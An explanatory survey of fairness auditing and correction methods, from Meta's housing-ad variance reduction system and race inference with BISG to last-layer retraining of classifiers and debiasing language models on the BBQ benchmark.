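A machine-learning module raises or lowers the bid based on a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance. It is trained on past ads to choose the change likely to reduce the variance for such a user. It doesn't receive anyone's race or sex, but the summary can still carry information about race, since otherwise the module could hardly shift impressions between groups.

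The variance measurement is also noisy because Meta adds random noise to each group's impression count to protect privacy. It adds noise again each time the ad gets a certain number of new impressions. The noise matters more for ads with few impressions. An error of 10 impressions changes a group's share by about 3 percentage points for an ad with 300 impressions, and by about 0.3 points for one with 3,000. Meta has not published how much noise it adds or how often.

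### The targets and who checks them

The settlement doesn't require a low variance for every ad. It sets the percentage of housing ads that must stay below a limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads with 300 or more impressions | Ads with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

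An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variances from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no ads of its own and has no other access to Meta's data. Since those totals use estimated race, the recalculation can't reveal mistakes in the estimates.

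The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running for housing ads since oversight was due to end. In May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* still required advertisers to declare financial ads, one of the categories to which Meta had voluntarily extended the system, but court oversight was still in place.

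Imana and colleagues found three weaknesses in the targets. The first is that the targets are based on impressions instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance if the eligible ratio of men to women is 50:50.

The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size, so Meta could meet them on small ads and ignore the large ones. Meta is allowed to exceed the 10% limit for estimated race on 19% of ads. Imana and colleagues examined how much this might matter using 32,867 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of these ads had 79% of the impressions, compared with 19% for a random 19% of ads. There is no evidence that Meta chose ads by size, and political ads may differ from housing ads.

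The targets also allow Meta to lower the variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to anyone new.

### A test with real ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ads with and without it. They used ads for things other than housing, such as a hair product, golf, universities and insurance, and declared one copy of each as housing, which switches the system on. They couldn't use real housing ads because Meta may reject a housing ad that the advertiser doesn't declare. They ran 36 pairs, each ad for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

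Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina's voter file, which records race. Each audience had 30,000 voters, split evenly between Black and white and between men and women. The researchers took the Black voters from some media markets and the white voters from others, so they could infer viewers' race from Meta's reports of where an ad had appeared.

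They ran 18 pairs to measure variance by race and 18 by sex:

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Variance by race below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Without the system, variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases. The system therefore worked on recorded race as well as on Meta's estimates, but Guidehouse's checks can't show this.

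The evidence has two limits. First, the researchers didn't know the true eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratio of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to be close to their own average. As a check, they estimated how many people on their lists Meta had matched to accounts. The matched audience was 43% Black, close to the 42% they had used. Second, because of the location trick, no postcode contained both Black and white members of the test audience, so the test can't show whether the system treats Black and white neighbours alike.

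With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Without the system, Meta showed the hair product ad mostly to Black women. In four of that ad's six pairs, both groups being compared saw less of the ad with the system on, so the lower variance did not benefit either group.

The voluntary version was also weaker for the hair ad. The ad's audience was 43% to 44% Black when it was declared as a housing ad, 55% to 60% when it was declared as an employment or credit ad, and 60% to 65% with no declaration. This comparison rests on one ad and three audiences per category.

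Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler approach, splitting the $20 into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, every group saw more of the ad than with Meta's system, at a lower cost per person. They warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and they don't propose this as a finished solution. The result does show that the higher costs come from Meta's design and not from the goal. However, they knew everyone's race from the voter file, whereas Meta would have to split budgets by estimated race.

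### What inference does to an adjustment

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a platform can only estimate users' race. Two postcodes, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 users, all of them Black or white. Northside's users are 80% Black and Southside's are 20% Black. The platform knows these percentages but not any individual's race. A housing ad reaches 30% of Northside users and 50% of Southside users, so the platform raises its bids for everyone in Northside until the two rates match.

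| | Northside, Black | Northside, white | Southside, Black | Southside, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| See the ad before | 25% | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| See the ad after | 45% | 70% | 30% | 55% |

The adjustment closes the gap between the postcodes but leaves the gap inside each one as it was. Here is the gap between white and Black users, in percentage points, measured in three ways:

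| How the platform counts each user | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| By recorded race | 28 | 16 |
| As the more likely race | 20 | 0 |
| As 80% one race and 20% the other | 12 | 0 |

The adjustment removed almost half of the real gap. But both estimates now show perfect parity, so the platform has no reason to look further. This is a bigger problem than understating the gap before the adjustment, when the estimates at least show that a gap exists.

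Meta's module uses a richer summary of each user than a postcode, so it might also reduce gaps between neighbours. But its feedback is based on estimated race, so it learns to reach people whose names and addresses suggest they are Black, and that estimate is sometimes wrong.

### A range instead of a number

The platform's data don't determine the racial gap, so counting users differently would not help. Kallus and colleagues treat this as a problem of combining two datasets. One has decisions, proxies such as surname and postcode, and sometimes outcomes. The other, such as the census, has race and the same proxies. If nothing links individuals across the two, many different gaps fit the data equally well.

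If half of the people in a postcode are in group a and half are in group b, and a lender accepts half of all applicants there, the accepted half could be all of group a, all of group b, or any mixture. The gap in acceptance rates between the two groups can therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

In general, if a share p of a postcode belongs to group a and the lender accepts a share m of everyone there, the share of residents who are both in group a and accepted lies between

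the larger of 0 and p + m − 1, and the smaller of p and m

In Northside, 80% of users are Black and, before the adjustment, 30% of all users see the ad, so between 100 and 300 Black users see it. In Southside, between 0 and 200 do. Across both postcodes, between 10% and 50% of Black users see the ad, compared with between 30% and 70% of white users. The gap could be anywhere from 60 points in favour of white users to 20 points in favour of Black users, so the platform can't tell which group is less likely to see the ad. After the adjustment, the gap could be up to 40 points in either direction.

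Better proxies would narrow this range, but more users wouldn't. If Northside were 95% Black and Southside 5%, the range after the adjustment would shrink to 10 points either way. Proxies that predict who is shown the ad also help. If the platform showed the ad to everyone in one postcode and nobody in the other, it would know the gap exactly.

Kallus and colleagues proved that the same problem affects gaps in true positive rates and in how often favourable decisions are right, except under assumptions they consider unrealistically strong. They worked out the narrowest ranges consistent with the data and applied the method to mortgage lending and to doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In both cases, stronger proxies gave narrower ranges. They conclude that any single estimate is spurious, though a disparity must exist if the range excludes zero.

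### Audits that understate or overstate

Many audits still use a single estimate. American insurance regulators have moved toward testing with inferred race, in a draft framework in Colorado and a circular in New York. Xin and colleagues studied the effect of putting inferred race into a regression, a formula that estimates how much each characteristic adds to a price.

They showed that the result for each inferred group is a weighted average of the true results for the people in it. Suppose Black customers pay $100 more than white customers for the same insurance. If 70% of the people an auditor labels Black are Black and 90% of those labelled white are white, the first group pays on average $70 more than white customers actually pay, and the second $10 more, so the auditor finds a difference of $60 instead of $100.

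This mixing shrinks differences if errors in inferred race are unrelated to prices, but Xin and colleagues found that they were related. They linked North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to car insurance premiums by postcode. The errors varied with each postcode's racial mix and wealth, and were related to the part of the premium that the other variables didn't explain. Differences based on inferred race could therefore be smaller or larger than those based on recorded race.

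Earlier mortgage studies had found that BISG tends to overstate disparities, probably because it identifies Black people best in mostly Black areas. If residents of those areas are poorer and lenders reject them more often, the people labelled Black have a higher rejection rate than Black people in general. Other studies found that BISG understated disparities, so an auditor can't correct an estimate without knowing the direction of the error in that setting.

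### Keeping the probabilities

To measure whether its ranking systems treat members fairly, LinkedIn weights each member by their BISG probabilities instead of assigning them a race. Someone with a 73% probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a Black member. Osoba and colleagues say the 6% of members who reported their race in a survey are too few for this measurement and may differ from those who didn't answer. A statistical correction for who answers got the direction of disparities right but did not reliably estimate their size, so LinkedIn combines the survey with BISG.

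The system is also built to prevent misuse:

- Survey answers go through a random procedure that sometimes replaces the true answer with another. With a privacy setting of 2, for example, the true answer survives 60% of the time and each of the five others appears 8% of the time.
- One team holds the racial probabilities and another holds the members' scores and outcomes. They exchange only encrypted data and decrypt only the totals.
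- LinkedIn computes the probabilities when it needs them and deletes them afterwards.

LinkedIn runs this in production and has tested two ranking systems with it. It solves a privacy problem but not the statistical one. In the Northside example, weighting users by their probability of being each race gave a gap of 12 points when the real gap was 28, and a gap of 0 when the real gap was 16. Weighting gives the correct gap only if, among people with the same surname and postcode, race makes no further difference to the decision.

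### When weak proxies may be enough

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, argue for using inferred race if the institution also has recorded race for a small part of its data. This condition is realistic, since Meta has worked with the survey company YouGov to ask users their race, and researchers have matched some American taxpayers to voter records to study whom the tax authority audits.

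They compare two estimates. One weights people by their probability of belonging to a given race, as LinkedIn does. The other fits a straight line to the decisions against that probability and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. In the example before the adjustment, the share who see the ad falls by 20 points as the probability of being Black rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the line gives a gap of 33 points.

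Elzayn and colleagues proved that the real gap lies between the two estimates if two patterns point the same way:

1. Among people with the same probability, members of one group do worse.
2. Among people of the same race, those with a higher probability of belonging to that group also do worse.

Before the adjustment, both patterns hold. Black users see the ad less than their white neighbours, and users of either race see it less in Northside than in Southside. The real gap of 28 lies between the two estimates, 12 and 33. The adjustment reverses the second pattern, so that users of either race see the ad more in Northside, and the estimates can no longer be trusted to bracket the real gap. Both are now 0, while the real gap is 16.

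To prevent this, their training method limits the unfairness that the line estimates from everyone's probabilities, while requiring both patterns to hold among the people whose race is on record. In tests on voter records and COMPAS, their bounds on the real gap were up to 5.5 times tighter than earlier ones, and the loss of accuracy from limiting unfairness was up to 5 percentage points smaller than with rival methods. The theory assumes that the people with recorded race come from the same population as the rest, which may not be true if the records come from a matched voter file or a voluntary survey.

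Zhu and colleagues went further in 2023 and argued that three suitable weak proxies can be enough without any recorded race. Suppose two groups, a and b, are the same size, and a proxy guesses membership correctly 70% of the time in each. The people it labels a are then 70% a and 30% b, and the reverse holds for those it labels b, so a real gap of 20 points between the groups appears as 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 points. Anyone who knows the 70% can recover the 20 by dividing 8 by 0.4, which is 0.7 − 0.3.

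The 70% accuracy can be estimated by comparing guesses with each other. If their errors are independent, two such guesses agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so an agreement rate of 58% implies that each is right 70% of the time. A third guess allows for error rates that differ between guesses and between groups. Less accurate guesses also have the advantage of revealing less about any one person.

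All of this depends on the errors being independent of each other and of the decision. Guesses from a surname, a first name and an address may all be wrong for the same people, such as a Black family with a common English surname in a white suburb. In the Northside example, the errors also depend on the decision. Guessing that every Northside user is Black and every Southside user is white is right 80% of the time, but dividing by 0.6 turns the 20-point gap before the adjustment into 33 points instead of 28, and leaves the gap of 0 after the adjustment at 0. The institution can't confirm independence without some recorded race, so in practice using weak proxies still requires a small sample like Elzayn and colleagues'.

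### Race and age read from an X-ray

Demographic traits can be inferred without names or addresses. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a language model that writes chest X-ray reports. During training, a small classifier tries to predict the patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal representation, and a penalty pushes the model to discard the information that reveals them.

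With recorded attributes, the gap between racial groups on X-rays from Boston fell from 6.2 to 3.5 points on one measure of clinical correctness but rose from 8.0 to 10.0 on another. Overall quality was slightly lower on both measures.

Many hospitals lack complete demographic records, so Bhosale and colleagues suggest filling them in with existing models that predict age, sex and race from the image. They tested models trained on two other American collections:

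| | Boston X-rays | Spanish X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, AUC | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Race, AUC | 0.89 | not tested |
| Age, average error in years | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Age group, share correct | 73% | 80% |

Bhosale and colleagues consider the problem of missing records effectively solved. Their figures for sex support this, but their model put more than a quarter of the Boston patients in the wrong one of three age groups. They report no adjustment that used the predicted attributes, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain with them. Errors in the predicted attributes could easily be related to the quality of the reports, because both models work from the same image. If poor images lead one model to misjudge a patient's age and the other to miss a disease, the patients with the worst reports are also the most likely to be in the wrong group.

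## Image and comment classifiers: retraining the last layer on a small second dataset

FairLLaVA is designed to remove age, sex and race from a model's internal representation, and it needs those attributes for its training data. Retraining only the last layer is less demanding and changes only how the model uses the representation. It needs the protected attribute for a small second dataset, sometimes a few hundred people. Unlike group thresholds, it doesn't need the attribute for the people the model is later used on.

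### Refitting one layer

In a neural network that classifies photographs or comments, the layers before the last turn the input into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer. Last-layer retraining changes only these weights:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, to minimise its average error.
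2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Discard the last layer's weights and fit new ones on held-out data, meaning records the network has not yet seen.

Step 3 is a logistic regression with the features as inputs, so it takes little data and little computing time.

This can work if a network trained on skewed data has learned the right features but weights misleading ones too heavily. Suppose a network has to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in its training data are women. One feature is +1 for blond hair and −1 for other hair. Another is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The network answers "blond" when this score is positive:

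3 × hair + 2 × sex − 2

The classifier is right about blond women (3), other women (−3) and other men (−7), but it wrongly gives blond men −1. Keeping the weight of 3 and setting the other two numbers to zero would classify all four groups correctly, and a few pictures of blond men are enough to show that.

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, tested whether real networks learn the right features. Their network, trained on celebrity photographs, recognised hair colour with 95% accuracy on average but only 27% in its worst group. They then cut the hair out of 29,300 training photographs, placed it on a grey background and refitted the last layer on 428 of these images. On the remaining images, worst-group accuracy was 86%, slightly better than the 83% for a network trained on balanced photographs. The original network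 had therefore already learned the features for hair colour, although the test was fairly easy because the hair came from photographs it had trained on.

### The datasets and the measure

Most of this research uses the same four datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Misleading feature | Smallest group in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | Blond or not | Sex | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 |
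| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity, such as Black or Christian | Toxic comments that mention none, 12,731 of 269,038 |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it, or neither | A negation word | Sentences that follow and contain a negation, 1,521 of 206,175 |

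Waterbirds and MultiNLI have no demographic groups, so results on them show whether a method can handle misleading features in general. In CivilComments, the attribute is the identity a comment mentions, which may not be the writer's own. A model that associates the word "Muslim" with toxicity will flag harmless comments about Muslims, whoever wrote them.

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the combinations of outcome and attribute. A high worst-group accuracy limits violations of equalized odds. If a hair-colour model is right for at least 90% of each group (blond men, blond women, other men and other women), the true positive rates of men and women can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and so can their false positive rates.

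The group a classifier is least accurate on is often small. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so a measured accuracy of 87% for them could be off by 5 points.

### Balanced groups, penalties and a free lunch

The method became popular after Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They refitted the last layer on held-out data with equally many examples from every group. To build this set, they took half of each dataset's validation set, kept every example in the smallest group and cut the other groups at random to the same size. For CelebA this leaves about 91 photographs per group. They repeated the random cut ten times and averaged the results.

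LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, compared this with methods that need more or less information about groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on the group that currently has the highest error.

| Method | Group labels needed for fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
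|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | None | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | All training data | 90.7 | 90.6 | 80.4 | 73.5 |
| Last layer, balanced groups | Held-out data | 91.1 | 89.4 | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| Last layer, balanced classes | None | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |

Refitting one layer on a few hundred labelled people came within about two points of a method that needs the sex of all 162,770.

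Mao and colleagues added a fairness penalty to the refitting step. It minimises

prediction error + α × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates)

with a larger α putting more emphasis on fairness. Earlier researchers had found that such penalties fail when applied to a whole network, because a large network can satisfy them on the training data without becoming fair to anyone new. The results on CelebA show this clearly. The gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates between men and women:

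| What Mao and colleagues trained | Gap, training data | Gap, test data | Weighted accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 91.4% |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 0.308 | 0.327 | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced groups | 0.100 | 0.207 | 90.8% |
| Last layer, with penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced groups and penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 89.2% |

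The balanced data here contained 1,569 photographs per group, including every photograph of a blond man in the training and validation sets combined. The network had already trained on most of those photographs of blond men, so the balanced data were not really held out.

The surprising result in LaBonte and colleagues' table is the last row, which balances only the classes, such as blond and not blond, and ignores sex. They also found that developers can split the training data at random, train on one part and refit the last layer on the other with balanced classes. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over ordinary class-balanced training on all the data. They called it a "free lunch" because it takes no extra data or labels, and both parts are equally short of blond men. But in the table, balancing classes scored 16 points below balancing groups on CelebA and did worse than ordinary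 training on MultiNLI.

### Why it works

Two of the three researchers returned to the puzzle in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). Their initial hypothesis was that neural collapse explained it. In very long training, the features of all training examples in a class can shrink to the class average, though the features of new examples still vary. Majority groups dominate these averages, so a last layer fitted to the averages would perform badly on minority groups. Refitting the layer on held-out data would then place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, which in some settings gives the best worst-group accuracy.

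None of this matched Hill and colleagues' measurements. The features had not collapsed on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the normal training time. The refitted layer was still some way from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin was a poor predictor of its accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

They then tested a simpler explanation, the balance of the held-out data. They deleted examples until minority groups were 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the size of majority groups, separately in the training data and in the held-out data, while keeping the total amount of data and the classes constant. They compared last-layer retraining with an ordinary network trained on both sets together, so that extra data could not explain any advantage of retraining.

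Retraining the last layer clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did worse when they were less balanced. The result depended mostly on the held-out data. On CivilComments, a last layer refitted at a given ratio scored almost the same as a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two scores was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. Average accuracy hardly changed.

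The gain from retraining the last layer therefore needs another explanation, and Hill and colleagues found two. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ordinary networks used for comparison were weak because they had been trained with examples from the smaller class shown more often to balance the classes. This lowers worst-group accuracy when the whole network is trained that way, but retraining only the last layer is more stable and undoes the damage. On Waterbirds, the held-out data used for retraining came from the validation set, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

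A few combinations of balancing methods still beat every ordinary network by more than the variation between runs, so balance may not be the only factor. Equal groups also aren't always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Balancing groups without knowing them

Balancing classes partly balances groups as well. In CelebA's training data it means keeping all 24,267 blond people and the same number of others, chosen at random:

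| | All training data | Balanced classes | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Other women | 71,629 | 12,550 | 1,387 |
| Other men | 66,874 | 11,717 | 1,387 |
| Blond men, share of everyone | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% |
| Blond people, share of men | 2% | 11% | 50% |
| Blond people, share of women | 24% | 65% | 50% |

Balancing the classes triples the share of blond men in the data, but they are still only 1 in 17 blond people, and sex still predicts hair colour. That fits the middling CelebA result. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing.

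Another approach gives more weight to the examples the network gets wrong, on the assumption that many of them belong to minority groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refit the last layer with a weight for each held-out example proportional to

(1/n) × exp(−γ × p)

where n is the number of held-out examples in the same class, p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer, and γ is a setting of zero or more. At γ = 0 this is plain class balancing.

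Suppose the held-out data contain 90 blond women, for whom the network gives "blond" a probability of 0.9, and 10 blond men, for whom it gives 0.3. The men's share of the weight in the blond class is 10% at γ = 0, 27% at γ = 2 and 55% at γ = 4, and calculating these weights requires no record of anyone's sex.

The method gives extra weight to mislabelled examples as well as to neglected groups. If 5 of the 90 women labelled blond are not blond and the network gives their recorded label a probability of 0.05, then at γ = 4 those five get 43% of the weight and the men only 32%. Real datasets, including Waterbirds, contain such mistakes.

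LaBonte and colleagues instead picked held-out examples on which the finished network disagreed with a copy saved earlier in training. The chosen examples included more people from minority groups, and only they needed outcome labels, sometimes as few as 20. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy reached 83.9%, against 73.7% with balanced classes.

Hill and colleagues expect that refitting on truly group-balanced data will remain the upper limit for all such substitutes.

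### When only some attributes are known

Methods that weight errors usually still need group labels on a small validation set to choose settings such as γ. A developer may also know only some of the relevant attributes. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* by revealing one attribute, such as race, and measuring accuracy in groups that also depended on hidden attributes, such as groups defined by both race and sex.

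Their own method also gives more weight to badly predicted examples. It finds the few directions in which the features of those examples vary most, and adds a correction to the network's scores that can act only along those directions. Here is the worst-group accuracy in percent, with one attribute known:

| Method | Chest X-rays, race known | Comments, mentions of Black people known | Comments, mentions of Muslims known |
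|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Last layer, weighted by error | 63.9 | 38.1 | 38.2 |
| Last layer, balanced classes | 71.1 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Last layer, balanced known groups | 63.9 | 66.5 | 64.1 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues' method | 73.4 | 66.1 | 65.2 |

Knowing one attribute helped little. On the comments, balancing the known groups beat balancing the classes by 3 or 4 points, which is about as much as results varied between runs. On the X-rays, balancing the known groups did worse, though both figures varied by 7 points or more. On the comments, weighting by error did worse than ordinary training. On records of heart patients, when no attribute was known, it did much worse, with 52.7% against 93.3% for ordinary training.

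Restricting the last layer to a few directions seems to matter. With no attribute known, the new method scored 75.3% on the X-rays, while the same weights with an unrestricted last layer scored 56.4%. Like every method that changes only the last layer, the new method can't help if the network never learned the features needed to classify a group correctly.

Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *FairNet*, change the inside of the network, but only for some people. A small detector estimates from the network's features whether someone belongs to the minority group, and switches on a correction if so. The detector learns from whatever attribute labels exist. Overall accuracy doesn't fall as long as

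(share of minority flagged) / (share of majority flagged) ≥ (1 − p)/p × (majority's loss from the correction) / (minority's gain)

where p is the minority's share of the population. If the minority is 10% of people, gains 20 points from the correction and the majority would lose 6, the right side is 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The detector must then flag minority members at least 2.7 times as often as others.

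Zhou and colleagues reversed the CelebA task, predicting sex with blond hair as the attribute. With partial attribute labels, their method's worst-group accuracy was 86.5%, about the same as for last-layer retraining (86.0%) and well above ordinary training (77.9%). Its overall accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 94.3% for last-layer retraining. Removing the detector, so that the correction applied to everybody, lowered overall accuracy to 94.1%.

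They also corrected a hate-speech model for race and then for sex. The equalized-odds gap by race fell from 20.1 to 9.8 points, and the gap by sex fell from 12.9 to 8.2. In a smaller model, however, the gap by sex in the rate of hate-speech predictions rose from 7.4 to 12.9 points.

### An added module that learns from partial records

An adjustment can also leave the whole network frozen and add something to its output. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, use

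adjusted score = base model's score + T(x)

where T is a small model of the person's features x, often just a linear formula. They choose T to minimise

average difference between adjusted and original predictions + λ × unfairness of the adjusted predictions

and the two parts can use different records:

| Part | Features | Outcome | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | yes | yes | no |
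| Staying close to the base model | yes | no | no |
| Measuring unfairness | yes | only for criteria that depend on it | yes |
| Judging a new person | yes | no | no |

The base model therefore learns from all the data, and only the records used to measure unfairness need the protected attribute. For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues proved that this approach gives exactly the same trade-off between fairness and error as adding the penalty during training. In their experiments, the trade-offs were also approximately the same for neural networks with a linear T. Producing a full set of trade-offs on the Adult census data took 12 minutes instead of 85.

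The added module's advantage appears when few records include the protected attribute. On the Adult dataset, with sex recorded for only a small part of the data, a penalty during training overfitted to those records. Stopping training early prevented this, but the poorly trained model did hardly better than a crude rule that ignores the model for a random share of people and gives them the favourable answer. The added module reached the same low gap in false positive rates with much better accuracy. The gain plausibly arises because a small module has much less room to overfit than a whole network, though this is one experiment on a dataset with known problems.

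Ţifrea and colleagues assume that the records with the protected attribute come from the same population as the rest, and leave other cases for future work.

### Held-out data from the same collection

Nearly all the results above assume that the held-out data resembles the target population. In CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the held-out and test data are parts of one collection. The gains there show how much balancing the data helps, but they are little evidence of how an adjusted model would perform on a different population. In Waterbirds, the training and test populations differ, because 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background, compared with half of the test birds of each type. But the validation set has the same even mix of backgrounds as the test set, so refitting on it amounts to tuning on the target population.

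Mao and colleagues took the frozen layers from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and fitted only the last layer to CelebA. With balanced groups and a penalty, the gap between men and women was 0.06, compared with 0.41 for a last layer fitted on unbalanced faces, and weighted accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. The frozen layers can evidently come from a different dataset, but the tuning data in this test still came from the same collection as the test faces.

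Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *SWiFT*, tuning a network on one collection and testing it on others. They trained the network to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using 45,489 images from ISIC, a large public collection. They then tuned it for skin tone on about 3,600 other ISIC images, balanced between light and dark skin, and tested it on Fitzpatrick-17k and DDI.

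Besides last-layer tuning, they tested their own method, which adjusts the whole network. It estimates how much each weight contributes to the gap between groups and to correct diagnoses, and changes a weight more when the ratio of the first to the second is higher. It also resets the last-layer weights with the highest ratios to zero before refitting that layer.

| Method | AUC, Fitzpatrick-17k | Equalized-odds gap, Fitzpatrick-17k | AUC, DDI | Equalized-odds gap, DDI |
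|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.601 | 0.113 |
| Whole network, balanced data only | 0.586 | 0.160 | 0.592 | 0.141 |
| Last layer, as in Mao and colleagues | 0.571 | 0.113 | 0.590 | 0.088 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.625 | 0.064 |

Last-layer tuning closed more than a quarter of the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k, but on DDI the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the benefit can therefore carry over to a new dataset, but the models diagnosed poorly even before tuning. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a model that barely recognises melanoma in anyone can have a small gap without being much use to either group. On Fitzpatrick-17k, the choice of network also mattered more than the last-layer adjustment. A different architecture, trained on the same ISIC images, had a gap of 0.047 and a higher AUC without any adjustment.

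## Language models: does debiasing on a benchmark carry over to decisions?

Yan and colleagues tuned and tested their melanoma network on the same task, using different photographs. Researchers who correct language models, a process called debiasing, often change the task as well. They tune a model on short questions about invented people, and someone else may later use it to sort job applications or loan files. The questions name the groups ("a Muslim man", "a 70-year-old"), so the tuning needs no demographic record of any real person. Of the fairness adjustments covered so far, debiasing has the lightest data requirements, but its tuning data resemble the target population the least.

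### One question in two versions

Much of this work uses BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Each question comes in two versions, as in this invented pair:

- **Ambiguous:** A wallet went missing at a party. Rosa, who grew up in a poor family, and Helen, who grew up in a rich one, were both there. Who took the wallet?
- **Disambiguated:** The same text, plus "The host's camera showed Helen putting the wallet in her bag."

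The possible answers are Rosa, Helen and "can't tell". The right answer is "can't tell" in the ambiguous version and Helen in the disambiguated version. In a companion question the camera shows Rosa instead, so the stereotype gives the right answer to about half of the disambiguated questions.

The bias score compares how often the model names the person who fits the stereotype with how often it names the other. Saito, Oba and colleagues, whose own experiment comes later, give the formulas:

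ambiguous score = (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all answers

disambiguated score = (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / answers that name someone

| | Fits the stereotype | The other person | Can't tell | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ambiguous questions | 16 | 4 | 80 | 12/100 = 0.12 |
| 100 disambiguated questions | 51 | 45 | 4 | 6/96 = 0.06 |

A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, and −1 means it always goes against it. A model can score 0 and still answer badly. One that always answers "can't tell" gets every ambiguous question right and every disambiguated question wrong. Some corrections push models toward this behaviour. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt to discourage bias raised accuracy on ambiguous questions but sharply lowered it on disambiguated ones.

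A loan file is ambiguous in much the same sense, because it doesn't show whether the applicant will repay, but the lender has to decide without the option of answering "can't tell". The people described in BBQ also have no outcome labels like a lender's, so its bias score doesn't measure any of the four fairness criteria.

### Self-Debias, step by step

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced several models to begin that reasoning with a stereotyped step, such as that a chief executive has to be dominant and so the male candidate fits. In 12% to 33% of cases the model then wrote something like "Wait" or "But", yet it usually went on to justify the stereotype.

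Their remedy trains a model to correct itself. They applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three stages:

1. They took 10,000 BBQ questions and collected two answers to each, an unbiased one from a stronger model (GPT-4o) and one from Qwen3-8B without safety instructions. They trained Qwen to give the unbiased answer, both directly and after seeing the other answer with a request to improve it.
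2. They cut the reasoning for the same questions at a random step and paired two ways of continuing, one fair and one stereotyped. Training made the fair continuation more likely and left the shared beginning alone.
3. They took 5,000 more questions without answers. The model wrote a biased first answer and revised it three times. If all three revisions reached the same conclusion, the last one became the preferred answer and the first one the rejected answer. They trained on these pairs and ran the whole stage twice.

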